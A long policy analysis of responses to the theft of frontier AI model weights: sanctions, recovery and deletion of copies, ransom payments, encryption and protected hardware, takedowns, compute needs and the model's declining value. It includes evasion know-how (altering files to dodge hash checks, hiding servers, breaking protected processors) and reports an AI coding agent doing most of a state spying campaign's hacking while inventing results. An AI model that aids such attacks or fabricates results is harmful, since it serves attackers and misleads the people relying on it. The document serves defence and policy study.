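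An executive order from April 2015, since amended, already lets Treasury sanction foreigners responsible for serious hacking from abroad. It also covers foreign companies that knowingly receive or use trade secrets stolen by hacking, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The order could therefore cover a Chinese lab that bought frontier weights from a freelance hacker, even if the lab had no part in the break-in.

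An insider who walked out with the weights on a portable drive might not count as a hacker, so a newer law would fit better. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 covers foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets by any method. The government first used it in early 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The targets appear to have been the Russian broker that bought Peter Williams's stolen hacking tools, along with people and companies connected to the broker. This is a close precedent for an insider selling stolen weights, but Williams had pleaded guilty months earlier, so the government already had a cooperative witness and a clear account of who had bought what.

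Sanctions wouldn't work well on weights that anyone can download. In 2022 Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that criminals used to hide cryptocurrency. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that Treasury had no power to block the parts of the program that nobody owned or could change, and Treasury dropped the sanctions the following year. The comparison isn't exact, because the developer would still claim to own its stolen weights. Even so, Treasury would have a stronger legal case for sanctioning the thief and the companies selling access to the model than for banning the file.

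### The April 2026 memo and the model-theft bill

The government's recent plans for punishing model theft are mostly about distillation. In a memo of April 23, 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House promised to share information with AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices for stopping the campaigns, and "explore" ways to hold those responsible accountable. The memo named no companies and imposed no penalties. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

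The threats became more specific in July, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". He also said the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). There is no sign that Treasury had acted on the threat by early December.

In Congress, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on April 22, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The bill would:

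- give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and the middlemen who supply them with fake accounts;
- create a public list of the attackers, with yearly updates to Congress for three years;
- require Commerce and its committee to vote on adding them, and some of their majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List;
- allow, but not oblige, the president to block their property.

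The bill was still pending in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

Despite its name, the bill may not do much about stolen weights. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that broadly supports it, criticises its definition of extraction for relying heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. That definition suits customers who query a model excessively, but a thief who breaks in hasn't agreed to any terms. A 180-day study is also too slow for responding to an urgent theft, and Commerce and Treasury can already do most of what the bill would authorise. The bill's main benefit would be the public list, which would make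 it more obvious when an administration had identified a culprit and chosen not to act.

### Would these measures deter a thief?

The case for deterrence is strongest for companies. An article in Just Security argues that Chinese labs gain a great deal from distilling American models and face almost no penalty for it, and that only the government can impose penalties severe enough to change this. It also argues that sanctions should be optional, so that officials can offer to withhold them if a lab changes its behaviour. The 2015 agreement with China on commercial hacking followed American threats of sanctions, which gives this argument some support, although the agreement didn't last.

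That bargain is harder to strike over weights. If a lab stopped distilling, the American developer would see the traffic fall, but nobody outside the lab could be sure that it had deleted a stolen weights file. The threat therefore has to deter the theft itself, which it can do only if potential thieves believe that the government would both catch them and act.

Chinese companies have reasons to doubt that the US would enforce its restrictions. When Commerce issued its November rule, the Republican chairman of the House China committee said China had been exploiting loopholes in export controls "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were meanwhile asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into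 the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore. CSIS notes that smuggling networks keep moving to new middlemen, so a blacklist soon goes out of date unless it keeps growing. A Chinese company that knows about the 100 unpublished listings might also reasonably conclude that a trade truce would protect it.

Sanctions would also hurt some Americans. Just Security warns that blocking a major Chinese lab would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on its open-weight models. The more such companies there are, the more pressure Treasury would face not to sanction the lab.

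These measures would do little to deter an intelligence service, which doesn't need American customers or banks, and a criminal gang may already be under sanctions. The measures are most likely to deter the commercial labs that might buy stolen weights, along with the cloud companies and investors those labs rely on, and a lack of buyers would give thieves less reason to steal.

Before any theft, Commerce could make the threat more credible by restoring a licence requirement for the unpublished weights of the strongest models. Taking them to China would then violate the EAR from the start, and anyone who knowingly handled them afterwards could be liable. Developers with foreign staff and overseas data centres would need exemptions, or they would have the same trouble Anthropic had in June.

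## Could the stolen copies be recovered or deleted?

Sanctions and export rules would not recover or delete the stolen file. Police might recover it if they reached the thief before the thief copied it again. Once it had been copied again, nobody would know how many copies there were, and seizing a drive that held the weights would not show that the thief had no others.

The government would have to find every copy, because a single complete one gives its holder the whole model. Suppose the FBI had a 90% chance of finding any particular copy, independent of whether it found the others. If the thief had made ten copies, the chance of finding them all would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. A careful thief would lower that chance further by hiding one copy much better than the rest.

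The claim by Wasil and colleagues that weights can't be "unreleased" is clearly true of weights on the public internet, but less clearly true of a copy that an engineer made a few hours ago.

### An insider who still has the drive

Agents have the best chance of recovering the weights when an employee has copied them but not yet passed them on. They can get a warrant to search the employee's home, or search the employee's luggage without one if the employee is about to fly abroad. They have to act before the handover, which could come an hour or several weeks after the copying.

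Customs officers have recovered trade secrets from a departing traveler before. In February 2007 they stopped Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer with a one-way ticket to China, at Chicago's O'Hare airport and found more than 1,000 company documents. The check was reportedly random, but a developer that noticed the copying of its weights the same day could give officers a name and a flight number.

If the engineer tries to upload the file from home, its size gives investigators more time, because a terabyte can take days to send on an ordinary connection. Copying it to a second drive takes only 33 minutes at 500 megabytes a second, a common speed for a portable solid-state drive. Agents who arrive the next morning would therefore have to look for other drives as well as online accounts.

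### A criminal's rented server

Hackers who steal a terabyte of data need somewhere to store it, and many rent space from ordinary companies. If the company is American, the FBI can quickly get a warrant for the files, and the company may cooperate without one.

In August 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit stole patient data from a group of hospitals in northern New York and stored it with Wasabi Technologies, a cloud company in Boston. Wasabi gave the FBI copies. The hospitals also wanted the data, to check what the gang had taken, according to TechRadar's *Hospitals ask cloud storage company to hand over stolen data*. On November 29 they sued the unknown members of LockBit, which allowed them to seek a subpoena against Wasabi, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals sue ransomware group*. Becker's Spine Review's *North Country Orthopaedic Group files lawsuit against unidentified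 cyberhackers* reports that Wasabi returned the data and that the hospitals expected to drop the suit because LockBit was unlikely to reply.

The hospitals waited about three months before suing, which would be far too slow for a developer. But seeing the seized file would help a developer even if other copies existed, because its own logs might not show exactly what the thief had taken.

Police sometimes seize the thieves' own servers. In February 2024 the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency took over the website of LockBit, a ransomware gang, after months inside its systems. LockBit had threatened to publish data stolen from Fulton County, Georgia, unless someone paid by February 29. The county didn't pay, the deadline passed, and LockBit removed the county's entry from its site. Experts told Krebs on Security (2024) that LockBit was probably bluffing because the FBI had taken the data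 in the raid. If they were right, the police had seized the gang's only usable copy. But nobody outside the gang could confirm this, and a criminal with a frontier model's weights would have more reason to keep a backup.

A server abroad is harder to seize. The student who hacked the school software company PowerSchool in 2024 moved its data to a server he had leased in Ukraine, according to the Justice Department's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). The FBI would have to ask the local police to seize a server like that, which police in a friendly country might do within days.

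Sometimes agents can reach a server over the internet without knowing where it is. Under Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, a judge can let them search it remotely and seize or copy its files if someone has used technology to hide its location. This provision dates from 2016, when more and more suspects were hiding their locations online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016). When the Justice Department proposed the change, it acknowledged that the rule would not authorise searches of computers in foreign countries, so the warrant would not cover a server that turned out to be in Moscow.

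### What the FBI has deleted by remote command

The FBI has repeatedly changed or deleted files on computers it did not physically possess. The four operations below might suggest that it could do the same to stolen weights.

| Date | Computers | What the FBI did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Hundreds of American email servers running Microsoft Exchange | Copied and deleted "web shells", scripts that let hackers control a server |
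| January 2024 | Hundreds of home and office routers used by Russian military intelligence | Copied and deleted stolen data and malicious files, and blocked remote access |
| August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 American computers and networks infected with PlugX, spying software used by hackers working for China | Triggered the software's deletion |
| Announced April 2026 | Hijacked TP-Link routers in more than 23 states | Collected evidence, reset the routers and closed the Russians' way in |

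In the Exchange operation, agents used the hackers' web shell on each server to send a command telling the server to delete the file at the shell's exact location (Justice Department, 2021). The French security company Sekoia had discovered that PlugX could also receive a deletion command. According to the Justice Department, the FBI tested this command to make sure it did not affect the rest of the computer, then obtained nine warrants.

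These computers belonged to victims in the United States, where a judge could authorise the work. The owners had good reason to welcome it, and the FBI tried to notify them afterwards. The Justice Department pointed out that owners could undo the changes made in the 2026 operation by pressing a reset button. A thief wouldn't cooperate, and a thief abroad would be outside the judge's authority.

The 2024 router operation is the closest precedent because it deleted stolen data as well as malware (Justice Department, 2024). Home routers have far too little storage for a frontier model. But if a thief stored the weights on a hacked company server in the United States, agents could use the same kind of warrant to copy the file as evidence and then delete it from the server.

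Investigators would first need to find the copies. PlugX responds to commands and the web shells had known locations, but a weights file does nothing until someone loads it, and a thief can rename it, encrypt it or split it up. Deleting most of the copies would also achieve almost nothing if the thief kept one, whereas removing PlugX from 4,258 computers protects their owners even if the malware survives elsewhere.

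Other governments can authorise this kind of work on their own territory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* (2025) reports that Sekoia's method was used in ten countries under a legal framework set up for the purpose, and that 59,475 deletion messages were sent to 5,539 internet addresses. A friendly government could help with copies on its own soil only if it knew where they were.

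### Paying a thief to delete the file

An extortionist might offer to destroy the weights for a price. No court can enforce that promise against someone it can't find, and paying may be illegal if the extortionist is under Treasury sanctions. The extortionist also sets the deadline, which is often only days away.

In December 2024, hackers demanded about $2.85 million from PowerSchool over the records of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. PowerSchool paid to have the data deleted and told its clients that it had watched the deletion, according to *PowerSchool paid a hacker’s extortion demand* (2025). In May 2025, someone used the same data to threaten four school districts. CyberScoop could not establish whether this was the original group (*PowerSchool customers hit by downstream extortion threats*). PowerSchool's chief executive told customers in a letter that the company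 had known the thieves might keep the data "despite assurances and evidence" (Gulati, 2025).

A court sentenced Matthew Lane, the PowerSchool hacker, to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution. He had forfeited only about $161,000, and roughly $3 million was still missing, according to CyberScoop's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison*.

Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, lost far more money. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million to a gang called BlackCat, according to The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*. BlackCat used freelance hackers and normally gave them most of each ransom, but this time it apparently kept all the money and shut down. Two days after the March 1, 2024 payment, the freelancer behind the attack complained on a Russian-language forum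 and said he still had about four terabytes of data.

A group called RansomHub then demanded a second payment, according to ITPro's *UnitedHealth Group admits to paying ransom after Change Healthcare cyber attack*. IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment* reports that RansomHub later leaked at least some of the data. BlackCat, which UnitedHealth had paid, may not have controlled all the copies, so it may have been unable to keep its promise even if it had wanted to.

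Ransomware gangs say they have to delete stolen data after a victim pays, because otherwise nobody would pay them again. LockBit made this argument in its ransom notes, but according to a National Crime Agency official cited by Krebs on Security, it never deleted data after a victim paid. Other gangs may have deleted data as promised, and such cases would rarely be reported, but a victim can't tell whether it is dealing with one of those gangs.

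In the latest large case, a gang called ShinyHunters said in May 2026 that it had taken 3.65 terabytes of data from Instructure, whose Canvas software thousands of schools use. Instructure made a deal and said that it had received the data back, along with "shred logs" showing the destruction of other copies, according to CyberScoop's *Instructure claims hackers returned stolen Canvas data after an extortion standoff*. It did not say whether it had paid. OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data* (2026) reports that the company admitted it could not be sure the data was gone for good. Getting data back also does little for an owner that still has its own copy.

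Thieves would be even more tempted to keep a frontier model than school records, which are mainly useful for fraud and extortion. A gang could use the model in its own hacking or sell it to a foreign AI company. A developer that paid a ransom could at best hope to delay publication. PowerSchool got about five months before the new threats, and a similar delay might be worth something for a model that will soon be out of date, but the gang could still use the model privately during that time.

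### A foreign intelligence service

No American court order would get the weights out of a foreign intelligence service's own storage, and asking that country's police for help would be pointless. The FBI would have to act before the service had the whole file. State hackers often send stolen data through rented or hacked machines in other countries, so for a few hours or days a warrant might reach part of the file.

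When the government can't get stolen data back, it can still try to limit the harm, as it did after Chinese hackers took about 22 million security-clearance records from the Office of Personnel Management in a theft discovered in 2015. Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the United States had to pull some CIA officers posing as diplomats out of their posts, because the absence of their names from the files put them at risk. China later said it had arrested some of the hackers, but there is no public sign that anyone recovered the records.

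An intelligence service can also keep a spare copy on a drive that it never connects to a network. Even a successful military or covert attack on the computers running the model would leave that drive untouched.

### Making a stolen file useless in advance

A developer can prepare for a theft by encrypting its stored weights and keeping the key elsewhere. A thief could not feasibly guess a standard 256-bit key, because a machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need about 10^51 years to try them all. The developer can keep the main key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key on request but is designed never to reveal it. Modern phones have similar chips, and Ladish suggested in 2024 that the industry develop versions to protect model weights.

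If a thief has taken only the encrypted file, the developer can re-encrypt its own copies under new keys and destroy the old keys. Nobody could then read the stolen file, even if someone later broke into the security module. This comes closer to recovery than anything the FBI can do, because it makes every stolen encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies held abroad and copies the developer doesn't know about.

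Destroying the encryption keys makes a stolen copy unusable only if the thief never got the decrypted weights. Computers can't yet run a large model on encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so an ordinary server decrypts the weights and holds them in its working memory while the model answers questions. An intruder with full control of the server can read them from memory and save them as a new, unencrypted file, which would still be usable after the keys were destroyed. The intruder may also be able to steal the working key that the server used to decrypt the weights.

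Some newer processors are meant to close this gap by decrypting data only inside a protected area that even the server's administrator can't read. The processor loads a program into that area, then sends the developer's key service a description of the program, signed with a secret built into the chip. The service releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the description matches an approved program. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server would see only encrypted data.

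This hardware is already in commercial use. Nvidia has offered a protected mode since the H100. In 2024, Microsoft began renting out machines that use this mode, and Apple built its own system mainly to protect users' data. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was researching the approach to protect both users' data and model weights. As of December 2026, it isn't publicly known whether any frontier developer keeps every copy of its strongest model inside such hardware. Research copies would probably be the hardest to confine, because engineers constantly modify them and examine their weights.

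Researchers have broken protected areas several times. The Foreshadow attack of 2018 needed only software running on the same machine, and Intel issued fixes. In October 2025 a team published TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing under $1,000 to spy on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The team extracted secret signing keys from recent Intel processors and used them to forge the signed descriptions. An attacker with forged descriptions might get a key service to send the key to an unprotected machine.

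TEE.fail requires physical access to a server, so it could help a bribed technician or a state that tampered with the machines before delivery, but not a hacker working from another country. Chip makers generally don't promise to stop such attacks, so a developer would still need guards and trustworthy suppliers. The developer would also have to check the approved program for flaws, because that program can read the weights and an attacker might make it send them out.

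For now, encryption is probably the best protection for stored files, because an engineer who stole an encrypted backup without the key would have nothing usable to sell.

### Proving how many copies exist

Even after finding a stolen copy, investigators would have to account for everything that happened to the file after it left the developer's control to prove that no other copies exist.

Investigators could come close to confirming that they had recovered every copy if the thief sent the weights to a single rented server and the police seized it quickly. If the developer's records showed one terabyte leaving its network and the hosting company's records showed one terabyte arriving, a second direct transfer would be unlikely. If only five gigabytes had left the server before the seizure, nobody could have taken a full copy from it, and even a heavily compressed copy would be unlikely.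 These conclusions hold only if the thief couldn't have altered the records and the hosting company had no backups of the server.

A portable drive leaves less evidence. Many solid-state drives keep a running total of the data read from them. If that total is well below the size of the weights, nobody has copied the whole file from the drive. If it is higher, the thief may have made a copy or merely checked that the file was intact. The thief's computer may also have a record of other drives plugged into it, which agents could use to identify other drives to search for.

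A thief's own assurance is much weaker evidence. Linwei Ding signed a statement for Google saying he had no copies left, weeks before the FBI searched his home. Before the PowerSchool theft, Lane told another company, "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now", while threatening to leak it. A shred log is hardly better, since anyone can fake one, and a genuine log shows only that one machine overwrote one file.

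Computer scientists have designed stronger tests of deletion. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed filling a device's entire memory with random data and making the device prove that it had stored all the data, which would leave no room for the old contents. This could show that a particular device no longer held the weights, but not that the owner had handed over every device.

Even a thorough search can fail to show whether every copy has been recovered. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a National Security Agency contractor who had taken home a huge amount of secret material over about two decades. Agents seized some 50 terabytes of data. Prosecutors never charged him with passing any of it on, but the government has not publicly ruled out that someone else obtained a copy.

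After a theft of weights, investigators could usually establish only a minimum number of copies. They might be fairly confident that no others existed if they had caught an insider within hours or seized a server with complete records. They would have little basis for that confidence if a criminal had had the weights for a month.

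## Could the use and spread of the model be limited once copies exist?

Containment could mean making the stolen model harder for the thief to use, or stopping other people from getting it. Limits on chips and cloud accounts probably wouldn't prevent a determined thief from running one copy, though they could restrict how much work the model does. Whether the model spreads would depend mainly on what the thief wanted it for.

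### Keeping, selling or publishing the weights

A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would probably keep them secret. Its advantage would last only while rivals lacked the same model, and publishing the weights would let American investigators compare them with the original. The service might share the model with a favoured company or an ally, at the risk of a leak. The US government would have little need to limit the spread of such a copy. It would be unlikely to succeed in limiting the copy's use, because the service could run the model on its own computers.

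A criminal group could use the model, sell it or both. Buyers pay more for something few others have, so the group might start with one or two private sales, but it couldn't stop a buyer from reselling the weights. Each sale also gives the police a chance to catch the group, because it has to deal with strangers who may be undercover agents. If nobody paid, the group might publish the weights, as ransomware gangs often do with stolen data.

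An activist who thinks everyone should have the model would publish it at once. The police could prevent this only by finding the activist before or during the first upload. Publication gives copies to the most people, but few of them would have the hardware to run a frontier model.

### The hardware a thief needs

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. A server usually has eight of these chips, with 1,128 gigabytes in total, so a one-terabyte model fits with 128 gigabytes to spare. The server needs the spare memory to keep track of each task, and long tasks take up more. If each AI agent needed five gigabytes, for example, the server could run 25 agents at once.

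A team of 10,000 agents would then need 400 servers, or 3,200 chips. Good engineers could reduce that number by spreading one copy of the weights over more chips, which leaves more memory for agents. But the agents' working memory alone would still fill about 355 chips, and the agents would work more slowly with so many on each chip.

Storing each weight in half a byte, a common form of compression, would let the same model fit on four chips. Bigger models need more chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Commey notes that the company recommends running it on at least 64.

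**A criminal group** could afford eight chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China by the research institute Epoch AI, lists cases in which Nvidia's slightly older H100 cost about $25,000. Smuggled chips can resell for up to twice the manufacturer's price. At those prices, eight would cost between $200,000 and $400,000, less than 2% of the ransom that UnitedHealth paid in 2024. Renting would require less money up front, about $770 a day for eight chips at $4 an hour each.

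Checks on cloud customers could cover much of the market, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a criminal group needs only eight chips, and it could rent them from a small provider, hide behind a shell company or hijack another customer's account. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) describes controls on remote access as weak or non-existent. It was still calling for a customer-identification rule that the Biden administration had proposed in January 2024. Closing an account would interrupt the group's work and might produce evidence, but the group could have a backup copy running elsewhere within hours.

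**A company** that wanted to sell a service built on the stolen model would need far more chips, perhaps thousands. A start-up that rented them from American cloud companies could lose access within days of the government identifying it. An established Chinese lab could switch some of its existing chips from its own model to the stolen one. That would leave it with less capacity to train its next model, and replacement chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-speed memory.

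**A state** like China could run the model on a tiny share of its chips. ChinaTalk estimated the country's computing power in two ways, from the supply of chips and from the computing demands of Chinese AI models. Both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same number of calculations per second. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate the capacity of one large site in Inner Mongolia.

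| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Available to China in total (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| Part of that total rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 (Epoch AI) | 81,000 | Not given |
| One server with eight H200s | About 8 | |

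The 3,200 chips in the example of 10,000 agents would equal about 4% of the Horinger site's capacity, though engineers would first have to adapt the model to Huawei's chips. Commerce's November rule may reduce the number of chips Chinese companies rent abroad, but even without any rented chips, China would have roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Counting in H100-equivalents may also understate China's ability to run a finished model. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, does only about 15% as many calculations as an H200 but is arguably better than an H100 at inference.

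Chip controls could still limit a state's most ambitious uses. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If both countries had the same model, American companies could run many more copies of it, which would matter in a race to automate research. North Korea would run short of chips much sooner, but it could probably get a few servers.

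### What takedown notices achieved

About a week after Meta offered LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, a system for passing pieces of a file directly between users. Other people soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI. On March 21, GitHub (2023) applied one of Meta's notices to a network of 403 linked repositories because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed its rights.

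The notices removed some of the easy places to get the model, but not the copies on people's own computers. In June, two senators complained that anyone in the world could get the model without oversight (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). That July, Meta released its next model, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so it had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the old one.

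Mistral took a more relaxed approach when one of its old models leaked in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, didn't ask for the model's removal. He commented on the Hugging Face post that the uploader "might consider attribution", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. In February a Hugging Face user called BarraHome complained in *Ethical issue(s)* that a re-uploaded version was stolen, then closed the complaint the same day. The model stayed up. Because Mistral didn't object, the case doesn't show whether a serious effort to remove the model would have worked.

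Deleting a model quickly may not stop it from spreading. In April 2024 Microsoft deleted its WizardLM 2 model a few hours after publishing it, because staff had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded and reposted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

In 2026, hosting sites still rely largely on complaints to identify files they should remove. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a site can generally avoid liability for a user's upload if it removes the file promptly after a valid copyright notice. The uploader can contest the notice. Courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights, since a training program rather than a person sets the numbers, but a large American site would probably remove a stolen frontier model without waiting for a ruling. No major site appears to have published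 a special procedure for stolen weights.

A site can block exact re-uploads by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from each file's contents. A user can evade a simple version of this check by changing the file slightly, for example by compressing the weights.

BitTorrent has no central operator who can delete a file. Its links are short lines of text, so anyone can repost one after a website removes it. The police would have a better chance of stopping the spread at the beginning, because nobody else can have the whole model until the first uploader has sent out at least one full copy's worth of data. For a one-terabyte file, this could take hours or days. If the uploader's internet provider cut the connection before then, downloaders would have only part of the file, unless the thief was also uploading from somewhere else. People who share a file on BitTorrent normally reveal their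 internet addresses to each other, so investigators could join in and record them.

The size of a frontier model would also slow its spread among hobbyists. LLaMA's smallest version had 7 billion weights, few enough to run on a home computer, and its largest had 65 billion. A model with a trillion weights would be about 15 times larger than that. People without suitable hardware could still use it through a company willing to host it, so notices to cloud providers might limit its use more than notices to download sites.

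### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

A stolen model gives its holder less advantage once anyone can download an equally good one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Open-weight models may lag further behind the frontier in hacking. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this gap a "preparation time" for defenders. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. On these figures, a thief who took a model on its release day would have about half a year before open-weight models caught up. Stealing it two months before release would add two months to that lead, but stealing it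 four months after release might gain very little.

The lead could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and argues that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap was also very wide in one test of hacking skill. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

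Open-weight models have improved since then. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But GLM-5.3 trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Officials judging how long a stolen model would stay dangerous would therefore need to compare it with open-weight models on the particular skills that worried them.

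Commey's 2026 model of when developers should withhold AI systems gives a formula for the decline. In the model, a group has a constant chance of getting an adequate substitute, at a rate of λ a year. If the original AI model would add *q* to the group's abilities, its expected extra value after *t* years is *q* × e^(−λ*t*), where e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the group still has no substitute.

Commey's example uses a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, which means an average wait of just over a year. Applied to a stolen model, that rate would leave 62% of its expected extra value after six months and 39% after a year. If the average wait were six months, which is closer to the gaps Epoch AI and AISI measured, 37% would remain after six months and 14% after a year. These rates are illustrations, and in reality a rival model tends to arrive all at once. The thief could also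 use the stolen model to build a better one.

The formula also helps explain why publication still matters after a state has the weights. Spies and large criminal groups can steal a model, distil one or buy access through middlemen. Commey assumes that casual attackers have almost no such alternatives, so their λ is close to zero and a public release gives them nearly all of *q*. That assumption looks less reliable as open-weight models improve. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards.

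Containing the stolen model achieves little once an equally capable one is free to download. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the White House's voluntary reviews leave out open-weight models. The US government may therefore not review the free model before its release.

### What a thief could do in a few months

The harm a thief does with a stolen model can last even as the model becomes less valuable. An intruder who uses the model to enter a network can copy data, install a hidden way back in, and keep access long after the model is out of date.

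Anthropic's tests indicate how much damage a thief could do with a stolen model in a short time. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code, and each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Such attacks work on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. By October 2026, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could also build attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. A stolen model would therefore need to be faster, cheaper or more reliable than GLM-5.3 to add much to this danger.

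Woodward and Rogoyski recount a 2025 spying campaign in which hackers working for China used Anthropic's coding agent for 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers attacked about 30 organisations and got into only a few, partly because the model sometimes invented results that people had to check. But they used an older model on Anthropic's service, where the company could detect them. With stolen weights, they could have run a stronger model without being monitored.

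Some other gains would last too. A lab could train its own model on the stolen model's answers, and a workable recipe for a biological weapon would stay dangerous after better models appeared. Measures to limit the model's use would therefore help most in the first weeks.

### Protecting the likely targets

Defenders can use the developer's original model to look for software flaws that the thief's copy might find. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. With access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

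Few organisations could match that. Mozilla has its own security engineers and can update most users' browsers automatically, while a hospital may have to wait for an equipment maker to test a fix. Rosen and Covino argue that early access gives defenders an advantage only if agencies and companies share what they learn in time to fix the flaws.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender is protected before an attacker gets an equivalent model by another route and before the weights become public:

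P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the time until publication, in years. After a theft, the formula can describe the race between defenders and everyone who doesn't yet have the model. Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5, so protection takes almost five months on average. With that value and a λ of 0.95, a defender would have a 42% chance of being ready if the thief published the weights after three months, but only 9% if the thief published after two weeks. If defenders needed only two weeks on average, the 9% would rise to 62%.

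Z.ai tried a planned version of this in August 2026, when it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing the weights publicly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work, with no date for a public release. After a theft, the two companies could admit more defenders to these programmes within days.

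Commey argues that if a state has an adequate substitute, withholding the original model no longer reduces that state's abilities. Withholding it then makes sense only if this prevents enough misuse by others to outweigh the protection that defenders lose. This is a good argument for letting more defenders use the developer's own service, but a weaker one for publishing the weights, which would also help casual attackers and couldn't be reversed.

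Defenders can take many protective steps without identifying the thief or the model. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far have mostly exploited old problems such as missing updates, default passwords and systems needlessly open to the internet, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A utility could start fixing these on the day it received a warning.

Preventing biological misuse requires different defences. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A thief could avoid or remove most of these safeguards. Some open-weight models are already less strict than American ones. GLM-5.2, for example, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

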